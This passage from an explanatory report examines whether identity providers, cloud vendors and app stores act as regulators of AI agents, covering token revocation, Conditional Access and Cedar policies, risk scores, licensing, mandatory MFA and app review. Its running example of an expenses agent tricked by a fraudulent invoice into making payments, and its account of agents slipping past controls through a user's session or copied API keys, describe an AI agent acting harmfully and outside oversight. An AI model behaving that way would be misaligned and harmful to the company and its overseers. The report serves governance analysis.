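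Parecki and colleagues deliberately leave the final decision to the relying party. The ledger firm trusts Okta to identify the user but keeps control of its own tokens. The grant must also include an agent identifier that the ledger firm recognises, so Okta cannot introduce an agent the firm has never dealt with.

This gives the identity provider more influence, since it can now block connections it previously could not see. However, it can block a connection on its own but not authorise one. Premise 2 of the argument, that vendors "decide, or help to decide" which agents get in, is therefore right about Cross App Access only in its weaker form. If the ledger firm continues to offer direct OAuth connections or API keys, an agent may also be able to avoid the identity provider's check.

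### What withdrawal reaches

Suppose the expenses agent receives a 60-minute token for the ledger at 9:00. At 9:10 the finance manager discovers that a fraudulent invoice has misled the agent, and disables its identity. The identity provider won't issue another token, but the agent still has the first one. If the ledger checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the agent's requests until 10:00. At one payment a minute, the agent could make 50 payments after its identity was disabled.

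After a customer withdraws an agent's identity, the agent generally keeps its access until its current token expires. If a 90-minute token is 10 minutes old when the identity is withdrawn, the agent has 80 minutes left. The relying party, such as a ledger firm, can shorten this only by rechecking the token or blocking the agent. A manager's fastest remedy might therefore be to telephone that firm.

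OAuth has a standard way for a relying party to ask whether a token is still valid, but Entra does not support it. Microsoft considers an extra query for every request too much overhead, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a set of tests by the German security company ERNW. Microsoft instead uses continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies relying parties of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account. The relying party can then reject a token before it expires.

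ERNW tested how many of Microsoft's own services support this. It obtained tokens for 780 services and could inspect 740 of them. Only 33 of those tokens, about 4.5%, carried the marker that shows support. Supporting services included SharePoint, Teams, Exchange, Microsoft Graph and Power BI, while Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault showed no sign of it. Even a supporting service can recheck a token only if the program requested that kind of token, and some of Microsoft's own programs did not.

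Where rechecking worked, it was usually much faster than waiting for the token to expire. SharePoint and Teams rejected most tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, though Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these times are rough. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

ERNW ran these tests with tokens issued to human users. Software gets narrower protection, which according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and requires the software's developer to opt in. Disabling or deleting the software's identity does trigger a notice. The page covers the service principals of a company's own applications and does not mention agent identities. Microsoft classes agent identities as a type of service principal, so they may qualify, but customers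 would be unwise to assume it.

The ledger firm is in a worse position because it cannot add support by itself. ERNW found that Microsoft offers no public interface through which another company's service can receive the notices. A customer can get some indirect protection by sending its traffic through Microsoft's network security product.

Rechecking can lengthen an agent's access if it fails. Microsoft allows tokens that support rechecking to last up to 28 hours, because the notices are meant to make a short lifetime unnecessary. If the expenses agent had a 28-hour token and was disabled after 10 minutes, but the notice did not arrive, it would keep its access for another 27 hours and 50 minutes. This would be unusual, since only 7 of the 33 services issued tokens that long. A more likely problem is that Microsoft's list of events does not include removing a role from an account. An administrator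 who reduces an agent's permissions without disabling it may have to wait for the old token to expire.

However, an earlier tester, Fabian Bader, found that Microsoft Graph sometimes rejected even ordinary tokens after an administrator had disabled the account, so the 50 minutes is a maximum. Microsoft is also extending its coverage, most recently to its Power Platform tools in August 2026 (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*, 2026). An administrator can trigger revocation by marking an application as compromised, but this works only if the application has the right kind of token (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, 2026).

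Okta tells customers on its support pages that its "kill switch" for agents is manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server. Existing tokens then continue to work until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. Okta's announcements give a different impression. Techzine reported that Okta could deactivate all of an agent's access tokens if the agent strayed from its task.

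Under Cross App Access, the ledger firm would have issued the token, and Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* states that each application manages the tokens it issues. Okta could refuse the expenses agent another grant, but the ledger firm would have to cancel the token already in use.

Amazon and Google store many credentials for agents, which creates another place to cut off access. In one arrangement, Google keeps a user's credential encrypted until the request reaches its gateway, so the agent never holds it. Blocking the agent at the gateway should then stop its next request. Amazon's vault releases tokens to the agent, and its listed features include no way to recall them afterwards. Google binds tokens to certificates, which helps stop thieves from using them but would not stop the expenses agent from using its own token.

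These delays matter more for safety than for a vendor's power as a regulator. A developer who breaks a vendor's rule and loses an identity for a month will hardly care that the withdrawal took 50 minutes to take effect, so the threat can still influence behaviour. But when a customer is trying to stop a fraud in progress, all the harm may happen in those 50 minutes.

### Directories that cover rival clouds

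The manufacturing company might run its expenses agent on Microsoft's cloud, a sales agent on Google's and a forecasting agent on Amazon's. An identity provider whose directory covered all three would have a much wider reach than one limited to its own cloud.

Microsoft is trying to build such a directory with Agent 365, its console for managing agents. When it released the product in spring 2026, Microsoft also began a public preview that connects the registry to Amazon's Bedrock and to Google Cloud. The preview finds agents on those platforms and adds them to the customer's list. Customers could not yet start, stop or delete those agents, but Microsoft said they would be able to "soon".

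Microsoft can find and list an agent without supplying its identity. If the forecasting agent uses an Amazon identity to read data on Amazon's cloud, removing it from Microsoft's list would not affect that access. Microsoft can also issue Entra identities to agents on other platforms, but an outside platform that creates identities under its own authority can make only 250 from each blueprint. Microsoft's own Foundry and Copilot Studio have no such cap.

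Okta's approach depends on other companies adopting Cross App Access. Okta says in *Give every AI agent an identity* that agents from any identity provider that supports Cross App Access can appear in a single Okta directory. Amazon offers identities to agents wherever they run, while Google's Agent Identity supports only three of Google's own services.

The same agent may appear in several directories, which weakens any single vendor's claim to decide which agents exist. The vendor with the most power over a particular agent is the one whose credential the relying party accepts. A company could change this by replacing several identity systems with one, because a single provider's rules would then apply to all the company's agents.

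### Agents the provider does not recognise

Agents need a credential or the system owner's acceptance (Premise 1), even if an identity provider does not recognise them as agents.

If the finance manager installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on a person's own computer, and let it work in a browser already signed in to the ledger, Entra would identify only the manager. Even registered agents can fall outside the rules for agents when they act for a user. EntraDiff records Microsoft's clarification that access policies aimed at agent identities do not apply in this case, because the user is the subject of the token.

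Microsoft is responding with tools that inspect the computer itself. Defender and Intune can detect OpenClaw on Windows devices and block the common ways of running it, and Microsoft planned to extend detection to other agents, including Claude Code. This may work on a company laptop, but it relies on control over the device rather than identity.

API keys create a different gap, because any program with a key that the ledger firm has given the company can use the ledger without going through the identity provider. Amazon and Google can keep the key in a vault and control which agents receive it, but only if the customer puts it there. Okta's *Manage AI agents* explains that Okta looks for unregistered agents by examining the OAuth permissions that employees have granted. This search might miss an agent that uses a copied API key instead of an OAuth permission.

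A company can also host an agent on its own servers and register it as ordinary software, or not register it at all. The vendors' products can support self-hosted agents, but only if the company chooses to use those products. Earlier versions of Microsoft's own tools created agents as standard applications, so some customers have unlabelled agents without having chosen to. In November 2025 Microsoft said that few organisations knew how many agents they had.

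The argument that vendors set the rules depends on their having power over agents in particular, but a vendor that sees only a person or an API key cannot apply a rule for agents. Entra could stop the manager's OpenClaw assistant by suspending the manager's account, but that would lock out the manager too. Vendors would have more power over agents if relying parties or employers required agent identities, but the pressure to adopt them would then come from those organisations rather than from the identity provider.

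### What a verified identity proves

A Cross App Access grant helps a relying party verify an agent's identity, but not judge whether the agent is trustworthy. The required entries identify the issuer, the user, the agent's application and the ledger firm's server, and record when the grant was issued and when it expires. Optional entries can add the permissions requested and how the user signed in. None of them describes how the agent has behaved or what it intends to do. An expenses agent that paid a fraudulent invoice would still pass every identity check, and the log would accurately record which agent made the payment.

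An agent can be registered without anyone inspecting it. At a company that lets all its employees create blueprints, an agent identity may prove only that one of them did so. The sponsor is a person to contact when something goes wrong, and may never have seen the agent's code.

Giving each agent its own identity makes it possible to respond to bad conduct. A company can trace payments to one agent and disable it without stopping the others, which it could not do if they all shared an API key. But someone, usually the customer, first has to decide that the conduct was bad.

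Microsoft sometimes makes a similar judgement itself. Its Entra ID Protection service assigns risk levels to accounts and software identities, and a high level can trigger the revocation of tokens at services that support rechecking. Customers can add a policy that blocks risky applications from signing in. Because Microsoft sets the criteria for risk, this feature comes closer to regulating conduct than any step in issuing an identity.

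## Enterprise policy tools and who writes the rules

An identity shows which agent is making a request, but someone still has to decide what that agent may do. Companies usually set these rules themselves, using a policy engine that a platform vendor supplies. The vendor can still influence the rules through the rule language, the default settings, the risk scores and the price. Microsoft has also imposed at least one rule on its cloud customers directly.

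### The parts of a rule

A typical rule for agents specifies which agent it covers, which resource it protects, under what conditions it applies, and whether it allows or blocks the request. For the manufacturing company, one such rule might be "The expenses agent may post an entry to the ledger if the amount is under £1,000."

AWS's AgentCore policy feature uses a rule language called Cedar. Adapted from a refund example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, with the gateway's address shortened, the rule would look like this:

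```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"LedgerTool___post_entry",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"expenses-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "expenses-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

The word "permit" is the effect. The three lines after it specify who is asking, which operation they want and which gateway the request passes through. The "when" block sets conditions on the agent's name and the amount.

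AWS explains that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so an entry for £1,500 would fail even if no rule specifically forbade it. A "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, so in an emergency the company could stop all tool calls through the gateway with a single rule that forbids everything, a pattern AWS documents.

The company could instead tell the agent about the limit. Xebia, a technology consultancy, describes an agent with separate tools for approving small, medium and large expenses. The tools' descriptions give the ranges, and the AI model stays within them most of the time. A Cedar rule enforces the ranges every time, because it runs outside the model.

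Microsoft's Conditional Access does its checking earlier. It is the part of Entra that decides whether to issue an access token, so it acts when the agent asks for a token and not each time the agent uses one. If the company keeps its invoices in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, it might fill in the form like this:

- **Assignments:** the expenses agent's blueprint
- **Target resources:** SharePoint Online
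- **Conditions:** agent risk is high
- **Access control:** block

An expenses agent that Microsoft rates as high-risk cannot get a token for SharePoint. A rule applied to a blueprint also covers any agent a customer later creates from it, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*. Customers can also label their agents, for example by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and block every agent with a particular label.

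### What the rule language can express

A customer can write only the rules that the vendor's software supports. For agents acting under their own identities, Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists agent risk as the only condition and blocking as the only control. Conditional Access therefore cannot express the £1,000 limit. The company would have to set that limit in the ledger or in another policy engine, such as Amazon's.

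Microsoft gives a technical reason for offering only a block for agents that work alone. When a person's sign-in looks suspicious, Entra can ask for multifactor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity such as a code or a fingerprint. An agent working alone has nobody to respond to that request. If the agent is acting for a finance manager, the company can require the manager to complete MFA before the agent gets its token.

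Companies have more options for controlling agents that have their own user accounts. For example, a company can require such an agent to run on a device that meets its security standards and is managed through Microsoft's Intune. An agent running directly in the cloud has no device to check, so this rule would always block it. Although the company writes the rule, the easiest way to comply is to buy another Microsoft product. Microsoft suggests running these agents on its Windows 365 Cloud PCs, for which it charges $0.40 an hour per machine.

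The language can also mislead administrators. A Conditional Access rule for "all users" does not include agents' user accounts, so an administrator who assumed that it covered the expenses agent would leave the agent unchecked.

Under the four tests, these limits are influence through design, not regulation. Conditional Access has no spending condition, but this does not mean that Microsoft wants agents to make large payments, and Microsoft does not penalise customers who set a limit elsewhere.

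### Default settings

Many customers never write any rules, so the vendor's settings apply. The best evidence comes from Microsoft's security defaults, a package of basic protections for organisations that have not set up their own. Microsoft turns it on for new tenants (a tenant is one organisation's area of the directory).

In the early months, Microsoft enabled the defaults for more than 60,000 new tenants, and only a few hundred organisations opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access instead. Microsoft later reported that 94% of 20 million customers on free tenants had kept the defaults. These figures do not separate customers who agreed with the settings from those who never looked at them. Either way, Microsoft's choice became the rule in practice for most of these customers.

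Conditional Access does not work while security defaults are on, so a small company that keeps Microsoft's recommended starting point cannot use Conditional Access to control its agents.

Microsoft is now writing more policy templates for agents. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) previewed a way to group related Conditional Access rules, with templates that include some for AI agents. It also advertises security templates in Agent 365 that a company can apply to each new agent added to the registry. If customers treat these templates as they treated security defaults, Microsoft's view of sensible agent policy could spread widely even though no customer is required to adopt it.

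Some tools leave more of the decision to the customer. Microsoft (2026) describes an AI agent, released as a preview in November, that finds gaps in a company's sign-in protections and recommends new Conditional Access policies. An administrator has to approve each policy, and the policy starts in "report-only" mode, which records what it would have done without blocking anybody.

Microsoft also adds some policies to customers' tenants itself. EntraDiff's *Conditional Access* log records one that Microsoft created in 2026, requiring users at high risk of compromise to secure their accounts. It applies to people, not agents, though Microsoft could presumably add one for agents the same way.

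### Risk scores

A rule that blocks high-risk agents leaves the main judgement to Microsoft, which defines agent risk as the likelihood that an agent is compromised. Customers can choose whether to act at low, medium or high risk, but Microsoft sets the criteria for each level. Sherweb, which resells Microsoft's products, offers its customers a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agents from all cloud resources.

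Suppose the expenses agent processes 400 invoices on the last night of the financial year, when it normally handles 20. The finance manager would expect this, but a system that detects unusual activity might treat it as a sign of compromise and block the agent. If Microsoft changed how it calculates risk, it could change the effect of thousands of customers' rules without any customer editing one.

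Whether this amounts to regulation depends on what the score measures. A score based on stolen credentials is a security finding, and most customers would want the agent stopped. A score that rose whenever an agent paid an unfamiliar supplier would be closer to a rule about agent behaviour. Customers and outside reviewers can tell the difference only if the vendor explains its criteria in some detail.

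AWS offers a numerical version. Its Guardrails service checks the content of a request and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the customer's Cedar rule compares with a threshold, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains. A customer could block requests at 0.6 or 0.9, which allows finer adjustment than three levels, but AWS still decides how requests are scored.

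A customer can ignore either company's scores, but this may become harder as vendors use them in more places. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) began previewing a continuously updated agent risk rating that appears in four of its products. It also announced controls that can restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without cutting off the employee's own access. These controls would help with the OpenClaw problem, in which stopping the assistant meant locking out the manager.

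The same announcement extends Microsoft's reach to rival platforms. When a customer connects a platform such as Amazon's AgentCore, Google's Vertex AI or Salesforce's Agentforce to Agent 365, the agents there automatically receive Entra identities. Microsoft expected to finish adding platforms in December. Customers can then apply some Conditional Access policies to those agents, so a Microsoft risk rating could block an agent that runs on Amazon's cloud, but only when the agent requests something that Entra protects.

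### The price of a rule

Until the summer of 2026, a company could use Conditional Access for agents with an ordinary Entra P1 or P2 licence. On June 17, Microsoft announced in *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) that customers would need Agent 365 to keep using it, bought either separately or as part of the larger Microsoft 365 E7 bundle. Microsoft planned to introduce the new plans between early July and early August. EntraDiff's *Licensing Conditional Access* shows the documentation changing from "will require" an Agent 365 licence to "requires" one.

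Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month on an annual plan, according to Microsoft's price list, *Improve productivity, efficiency, and security*. Microsoft lists E7 at $99. Neither price has changed since the products launched on May 1.

The licences are for people, and agents do not need their own. In the July version of its licensing questions and answers, Microsoft requires a licence for anyone who delegates access to an agent, and for the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent that acts under its own rights. One licensed person can oversee any number of agents. If the expenses agent used only its own rights, the finance manager's licence might be enough, at $180 a year. If 100 employees delegated their access to the agent, the licences would cost $18,000 a year. More people could need licences, because the same document also mentions those who merely interact with agents that use the paid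 features. Microsoft admits that its guidance is hard to apply, since customers have limited ways to see who uses which agent.

Customers also need another subscription before they can buy Agent 365, and Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about which one. The July document requires large companies to have Microsoft 365 E5 or two separate security packages, and excludes staff who have only the cheaper E3. About a week later, *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026) recorded a change to Microsoft's Conditional Access instructions, which now accept Agent 365 with E3 or Entra P1. *Licensing Agent Id* (2026) recorded that another page, changed the same day, removed a similar option and listed E5 among the requirements.

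The difference matters to a company on E3, because moving 100 employees to E5 would add $25,200 a year to the $18,000 for Agent 365. The $25,200 figure is based on ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier*, written shortly before the May launch, which lists E3 at $36 per user per month and E5 at $57.

Customers without the licence still get some control. Any Microsoft cloud subscription includes agent identities, the registry, basic usage figures, audit logs and the ability to block or delete an agent by hand. The paid features include Conditional Access, risk detection, controls on the tools an agent can use, and automatic management of old agents. A company that doesn't pay could block its expenses agent after noticing a problem, but it could not have Entra block the agent automatically when its risk level rose.

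The price affects which agents have automatic checks, even though it is not a rule of conduct. Smaller companies may be the most likely to go without these checks, and they also tend to have fewer staff who could watch their agents. Some will presumably buy another vendor's product instead, although the way Microsoft bundles these features may discourage that.

### When the vendor writes the rule

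The clearest precedent for a vendor imposing a rule of conduct on its customers is Microsoft's security defaults, which apply to people signing in. The defaults include MFA, and customers can turn them off. Microsoft at first left out tenants created before October 2019. A few years later, when the defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, it extended them to older tenants that had never changed their security settings. SC Media reported that the extension would protect another 60 million accounts and would leave out customers already using Conditional Access.

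Microsoft then made MFA compulsory for people who manage services on Azure, its cloud platform. It announced the requirement in August 2024 and introduced it in stages:

- **October 2024:** Microsoft began requiring MFA for people who signed in to the Azure portal and the Entra and Intune admin centres to view or change anything.
- **February 2025:** It began extending the requirement to the Microsoft 365 admin centre.
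- **March 2025:** Enforcement for the Azure portal reached every Azure tenant, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*.
- **October 2025:** Microsoft began enforcing MFA for people who create, change or delete Azure resources through command-line tools and other programs.

Customers cannot opt out, but Microsoft let those with complex systems postpone the last stage until July 1, 2026, and they can still ask its support staff to lift enforcement temporarily. The rule covers test tenants, guests and emergency accounts, and it overrides any exceptions in a customer's own policies. Microsoft does not apply it in its separate clouds for the US government, or to people who only use an application hosted on Azure.

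Microsoft requires a second proof of identity from human accounts that manage Azure, even when software is using them, but exempts the identities it provides for software. If an engineer let an AI agent manage the company's Azure servers under the engineer's own login, the agent might not be able to supply that proof. The company would then have to give the agent a software identity. So a rule written for people already affects how companies deploy some agents.

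The evidence that MFA protects accounts is strong, but the size of the effect is less certain. Microsoft says its research shows MFA can block more than 99.2% of attacks that take over accounts, but this figure is for MFA in general and does not measure the effect of making it compulsory. Microsoft also reports 80% less compromise among tenants with security defaults than among all its tenants. These groups differ in other ways, however. Tenants with the defaults were mostly newer, and they may have had fewer old systems or attracted fewer attackers. Microsoft's staged rollout would have allowed a better estimate, by comparing the same tenants before and after enforcement, alongside similar tenants whose enforcement came later.

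Phishing can defeat some forms of MFA, such as codes sent by text message. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that 57% of organisations still used sign-in methods with this weakness. It has tightened its own rules to address the problem. Passkeys, which resist phishing, became the default in September 2026, and Microsoft plans to stop providing text and voice codes in February 2027.

The Azure requirement passes the first three tests. It is a general rule about how administrators must behave, and Microsoft checks every relevant sign-in and refuses to carry out the operation if the person has not complied. It probably passes the fourth for companies that have built their systems on Azure, especially as other cloud companies have similar rules. Microsoft cites Amazon's MFA requirements as an example.

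However, the requirement governs only how people prove who they are, not what they do afterwards, and Microsoft justifies it partly as protection for its own platform. Requiring agents to have a registered identity would be a small step from this precedent, but barring them from paying new suppliers without approval would be a much larger one, because it would replace the customer's business judgement as well as its security settings.

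### What surveys can measure

How much these tools matter depends on how many organisations use them. Microsoft says more than 50 million agents have been registered in Agent 365 since May 2026, but an agent can be registered without having any rules applied to it.

On its sales page for Entra Agent ID, Microsoft cites a September 2025 survey by the consulting firm KPMG of 130 business leaders at American organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The survey found that 42% of these organisations had deployed agents and 78% were concerned about cybersecurity for agents. Microsoft does not give the wording of the questions, or say how many organisations had written policies for their agents or had suffered an incident involving one.

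Even if KPMG had chosen the 130 leaders at random, the 42% figure would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The figure cannot be extended to small companies or other countries, and it is more than a year old in a market that has changed quickly. The 78% figure measures worry, which is easy to report and useful to a company selling security products. KPMG also sells advice on adopting AI, and Microsoft chose which results to put on its page.

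The figures Otsuka and colleagues cite are more relevant to policies. If only about a fifth of organisations treat agents as independent identities, most of the others cannot yet write a Conditional Access rule for a particular agent. They might still control their agents through a gateway or in the systems the agents use, so the share does not measure how many organisations have policies of any kind.

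A better survey would ask about specific events, such as whether an agent had made an unauthorised payment in the past year. Even then, leaders could report only the incidents they knew about. Companies with good policy tools might report more incidents than companies without them because the tools record what agents do. A vendor's survey could not separate that effect from a real difference in safety. Researchers would need records from comparable companies, or from the same companies before and after they introduced a policy.

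### Is the vendor only a toolmaker?

Microsoft and Amazon supply the software, but their customers decide what agents may do. A customer can set an expenses agent's limit at £1,000 or £5,000 and change it whenever it likes, and the vendor has no opinion on the amount. If the agent makes a bad payment within that limit, the customer made the mistake, and calling the vendor a regulator would hide the customer's responsibility.

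This argument is right about most rules in AgentCore. The customer writes the conditions, and AWS evaluates them and refuses anything the customer has not permitted, so the customer stays in charge. The argument is also right about most Conditional Access rules that depend on the customer's own labels, such as a rule that blocks every agent handling confidential data. For the employees who build and use agents, the regulator is their employer.

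The comparison with locks fails when the vendor keeps some control after the sale. A useful check is whether the customer could have adopted the opposite rule. The manufacturing company could raise or remove its £1,000 limit, so that rule is its own. It could turn off security defaults, although most customers do not. It could decline to act on Microsoft's risk scores, but using them would mean relying on Microsoft's judgement about which agents are dangerous. It could not exempt its administrators from MFA on Azure, even with a considered reason and a written policy allowing the exemption.

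The toolmaker argument therefore fails completely for compulsory rules and partly for risk scores. For defaults, its strength depends on whether customers know about the setting and can realistically change it. A large company with a security team can replace Microsoft's templates with its own and stay in charge of its agents. A small company may have neither the staff nor the licence to do this, which can make Microsoft the main rule-maker for its agents.

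## Admission to app stores and agent marketplaces

The policy tools that Microsoft and Amazon sell govern agents that a company has already chosen. A store owner can act earlier, by deciding which products the company can choose from. This is admission control, which requires developers to get a platform's permission before users can find or install their products. App stores have worked this way for years, so they provide much better evidence than the main agent marketplaces, which are only a year or two old.

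### App review

In most countries, ordinary iPhone users can get apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple checks every app and update against published guidelines, and developers can correct and resubmit those it rejects. According to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026), both people and AI review submissions, and fraudulent apps still occasionally get through.

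Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions and 2,093,244 rejections, a rejection rate of 23%. The rate in 2024 was about 25%, based on figures in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Both rates are shares of submissions, not of apps, since one app may go through review several times. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection.

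App review is mostly quality control, with a smaller set of rules about how apps treat people. About 65% of rejections cited the performance guidelines, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features, while 24% cited the legal guidelines, which include privacy, and 7% cited the safety guidelines. One rejection can cite several guidelines.

Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store. It attributed 90,608 of these removals to fraud and 72,271 to a clear-out of outdated apps. Governments demanded the removal of 2,045 apps, including 1,213 in Russia. In these cases Apple enforces a state's decision rather than its own, and it removes the app only in the country concerned.

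Developers appealed against 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It also restored 499 closed developer accounts after 10,127 appeals, or 4.9%. Apple says most of these appeals come from developers it removed for fraud or illegality. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if Apple were reluctant to reverse its decisions. An independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of the failed appeals to find out. Very few developers use the separate complaint system that Apple runs under EU law. It received 48 complaints in the year to July 2025 and took about four days to process each one, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

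For developers, app review meets all four criteria for a de facto regulator. Apple writes general rules, checks every submission and can remove an app or close an account. The App Store has about 893 million visitors in an average week, so few developers can realistically leave.

### App Tracking Transparency

Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule has worked much like a privacy law. Since April 2021, it has required apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Advertisers had relied on an identifier that iPhones supplied to any app unless the user turned it off in settings. Now the app must show a standard prompt, and the phone withholds the identifier if the user declines.

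Apple enforces the rule partly through the phone's software, which stops an app from reading the identifier without permission. Apple also forbids substitutes such as fingerprinting, which recognises a phone by combining details such as its model, language and software version. The phone cannot easily prevent fingerprinting, so Apple relies on app review and the threat of removal.

The rule resembles the consent requirements in European privacy law, but Apple applied it worldwide, including in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. Apple did not need legislation to impose it, and developers could not negotiate exceptions.

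Apple's rule that apps must get permission before tracking users had a mixed effect. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the rule took effect. The apps could no longer read the advertising identifier without permission, but on average they contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code that collects data for advertisers and analytics firms) as before. The researchers also found nine apps sharing an identifier derived from fingerprinting, in breach of Apple's rules. The part of the rule that software enforces therefore worked better than the part that depends on inspection. However, the number of libraries is a rough measure of tracking because it does not show how much data each one still collects.

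In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) examined whether the change benefited users. They compared areas of the United States with different shares of iPhone users and estimated that a 10% larger share led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud after the change. iPhone owners differ from other people in income and habits, so the estimate is right only if fraud in these areas would have followed similar trends without the change.

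Competition authorities objected to the design of the rule. In March 2025 France's authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French consent law, so app publishers had to show a second one of their own. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to prevent it. Apple showed users of its own apps at most one prompt. In December 2025 Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million over the same double prompt and said Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers ask once.

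Apple sells advertising too, so it was writing rules for its competitors. Agent platforms could easily end up in the same position. If Microsoft required every agent in its store to ask the finance manager before sending an invoice to another company's service, the rule might prevent data leaks. But if Microsoft's own agents did not have to ask, or asked in a less alarming way, the rule would also steer customers towards Microsoft. The French decision suggests judging the purpose of such a rule separately from its design. Outside review can also be slow, as almost four years passed between the launch of Apple's prompt and the fine.

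### Fees and the Epic case

A company that controls admission can also charge for it. Apple takes 15% to 30% of purchases made inside apps. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over the App Store's payment rules. In 2021 a federal judge ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways of paying.

Apple allowed the links but still charged a commission of 12% to 27% (MacRumors, 2026) on purchases made within seven days of a user following one (TechSpot, *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*). A developer who switched from the 30% rate to the 27% rate would save 30 cents on a $10 purchase and would have to pay a card processor out of that. Few developers used the links.

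In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December but decided that a complete ban went too far. It said Apple may charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the purchases, and sent the case back to the judge to set a rate, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*.

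The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear one of the questions in Apple's appeal. According to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*, Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order. The docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) shows that Justice Elena Kagan refused on August 13 to pause the lower court's work, and that the justices will hear arguments on January 11, 2027. Meanwhile, the dispute over the commission continues, according to PYMNTS.

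In November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft asked the Supreme Court to uphold the contempt ruling against Apple (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Microsoft runs its own agent marketplace, so it may later face the same arguments.

The case shows that a platform can comply with an order to open up and still charge fees that make the opening nearly useless. Apple has kept its power to review apps. A court that wanted to open an agent marketplace would probably have to consider fees as well as access.

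### Android developer verification

Google is extending admission control beyond its own store. Android users have always been able to install apps from other sources (sideloading). Google now wants developers to verify their identity and register their apps even if they never use Google Play.

The requirement took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It first covered seven stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi. Google will start expanding it worldwide in January 2027 and, over several months, extend it to every source of apps on certified Android devices, according to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

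An unregistered app will still run, but installing it takes effort. The user has to:

1. find a setting in the phone's developer options and turn it on;
2. unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them;
3. restart the phone and wait 24 hours;
4. return to the setting and allow such apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

People with technical skills can avoid the wait by installing the app from a computer. Google (2026) explains that students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID.

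Google's reason is that it found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play (*Android developer verification*, 2026). It argues that criminals use anonymity to spread malware repeatedly. The delay should also help people whom a scammer is instructing over the phone. However, the two sources of apps differ in many ways, and Google does not say whether the figure is a rate per installation. The figure also does not show how much malware an identity check would prevent, since a criminal may be able to use somebody else's documents. The staged launch could provide better evidence if Google published infection rates for the first four countries and for similar countries that joined later.

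Keep Android Open, a campaign against the policy, objects that developers will have to accept Google's terms, pay it a fee and give it government identification before they can share software with their own communities. The campaign overstates its case when it says Google will block unregistered apps "irrevocably", because users can still install them by a longer route that includes a day's wait. Most people will not wait a day to try an app, though, so for a developer who wants a wide audience the effect may be little different from a block.

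The rule is about who made an app, not what the app does, much like Microsoft's requirement that every agent in Entra have a sponsor. It applies far more widely, though, because it covers apps in stores that Google does not own. A firm that offers an expenses agent as an Android app on its own website will need to register too, or ask its customers to follow the four steps.

### What agent marketplaces check

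The large business marketplaces concentrate on different risks. Salesforce and AWS focus mainly on software security. Salesforce reviews the security of a product's code before listing it, and AWS checks for known vulnerabilities in software supplied in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Microsoft verifies the publisher and tests whether an agent works and whether it gives harmful answers. Google Cloud reviews sellers' products and gives a separate designation to agents it has validated for Gemini Enterprise, its workplace AI product.

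OpenAI's directory of apps that work inside ChatGPT, which opened to submissions in December 2025, is more like a consumer app store. Its guidelines at the time required apps to be suitable for users aged 13 and over and to ask only for the data they needed. The guidelines also governed developers' business, not just the safety of their products, by letting apps sell physical goods but not digital ones. An office supplier, for example, could have sold toner through ChatGPT but not a subscription to accounting software.

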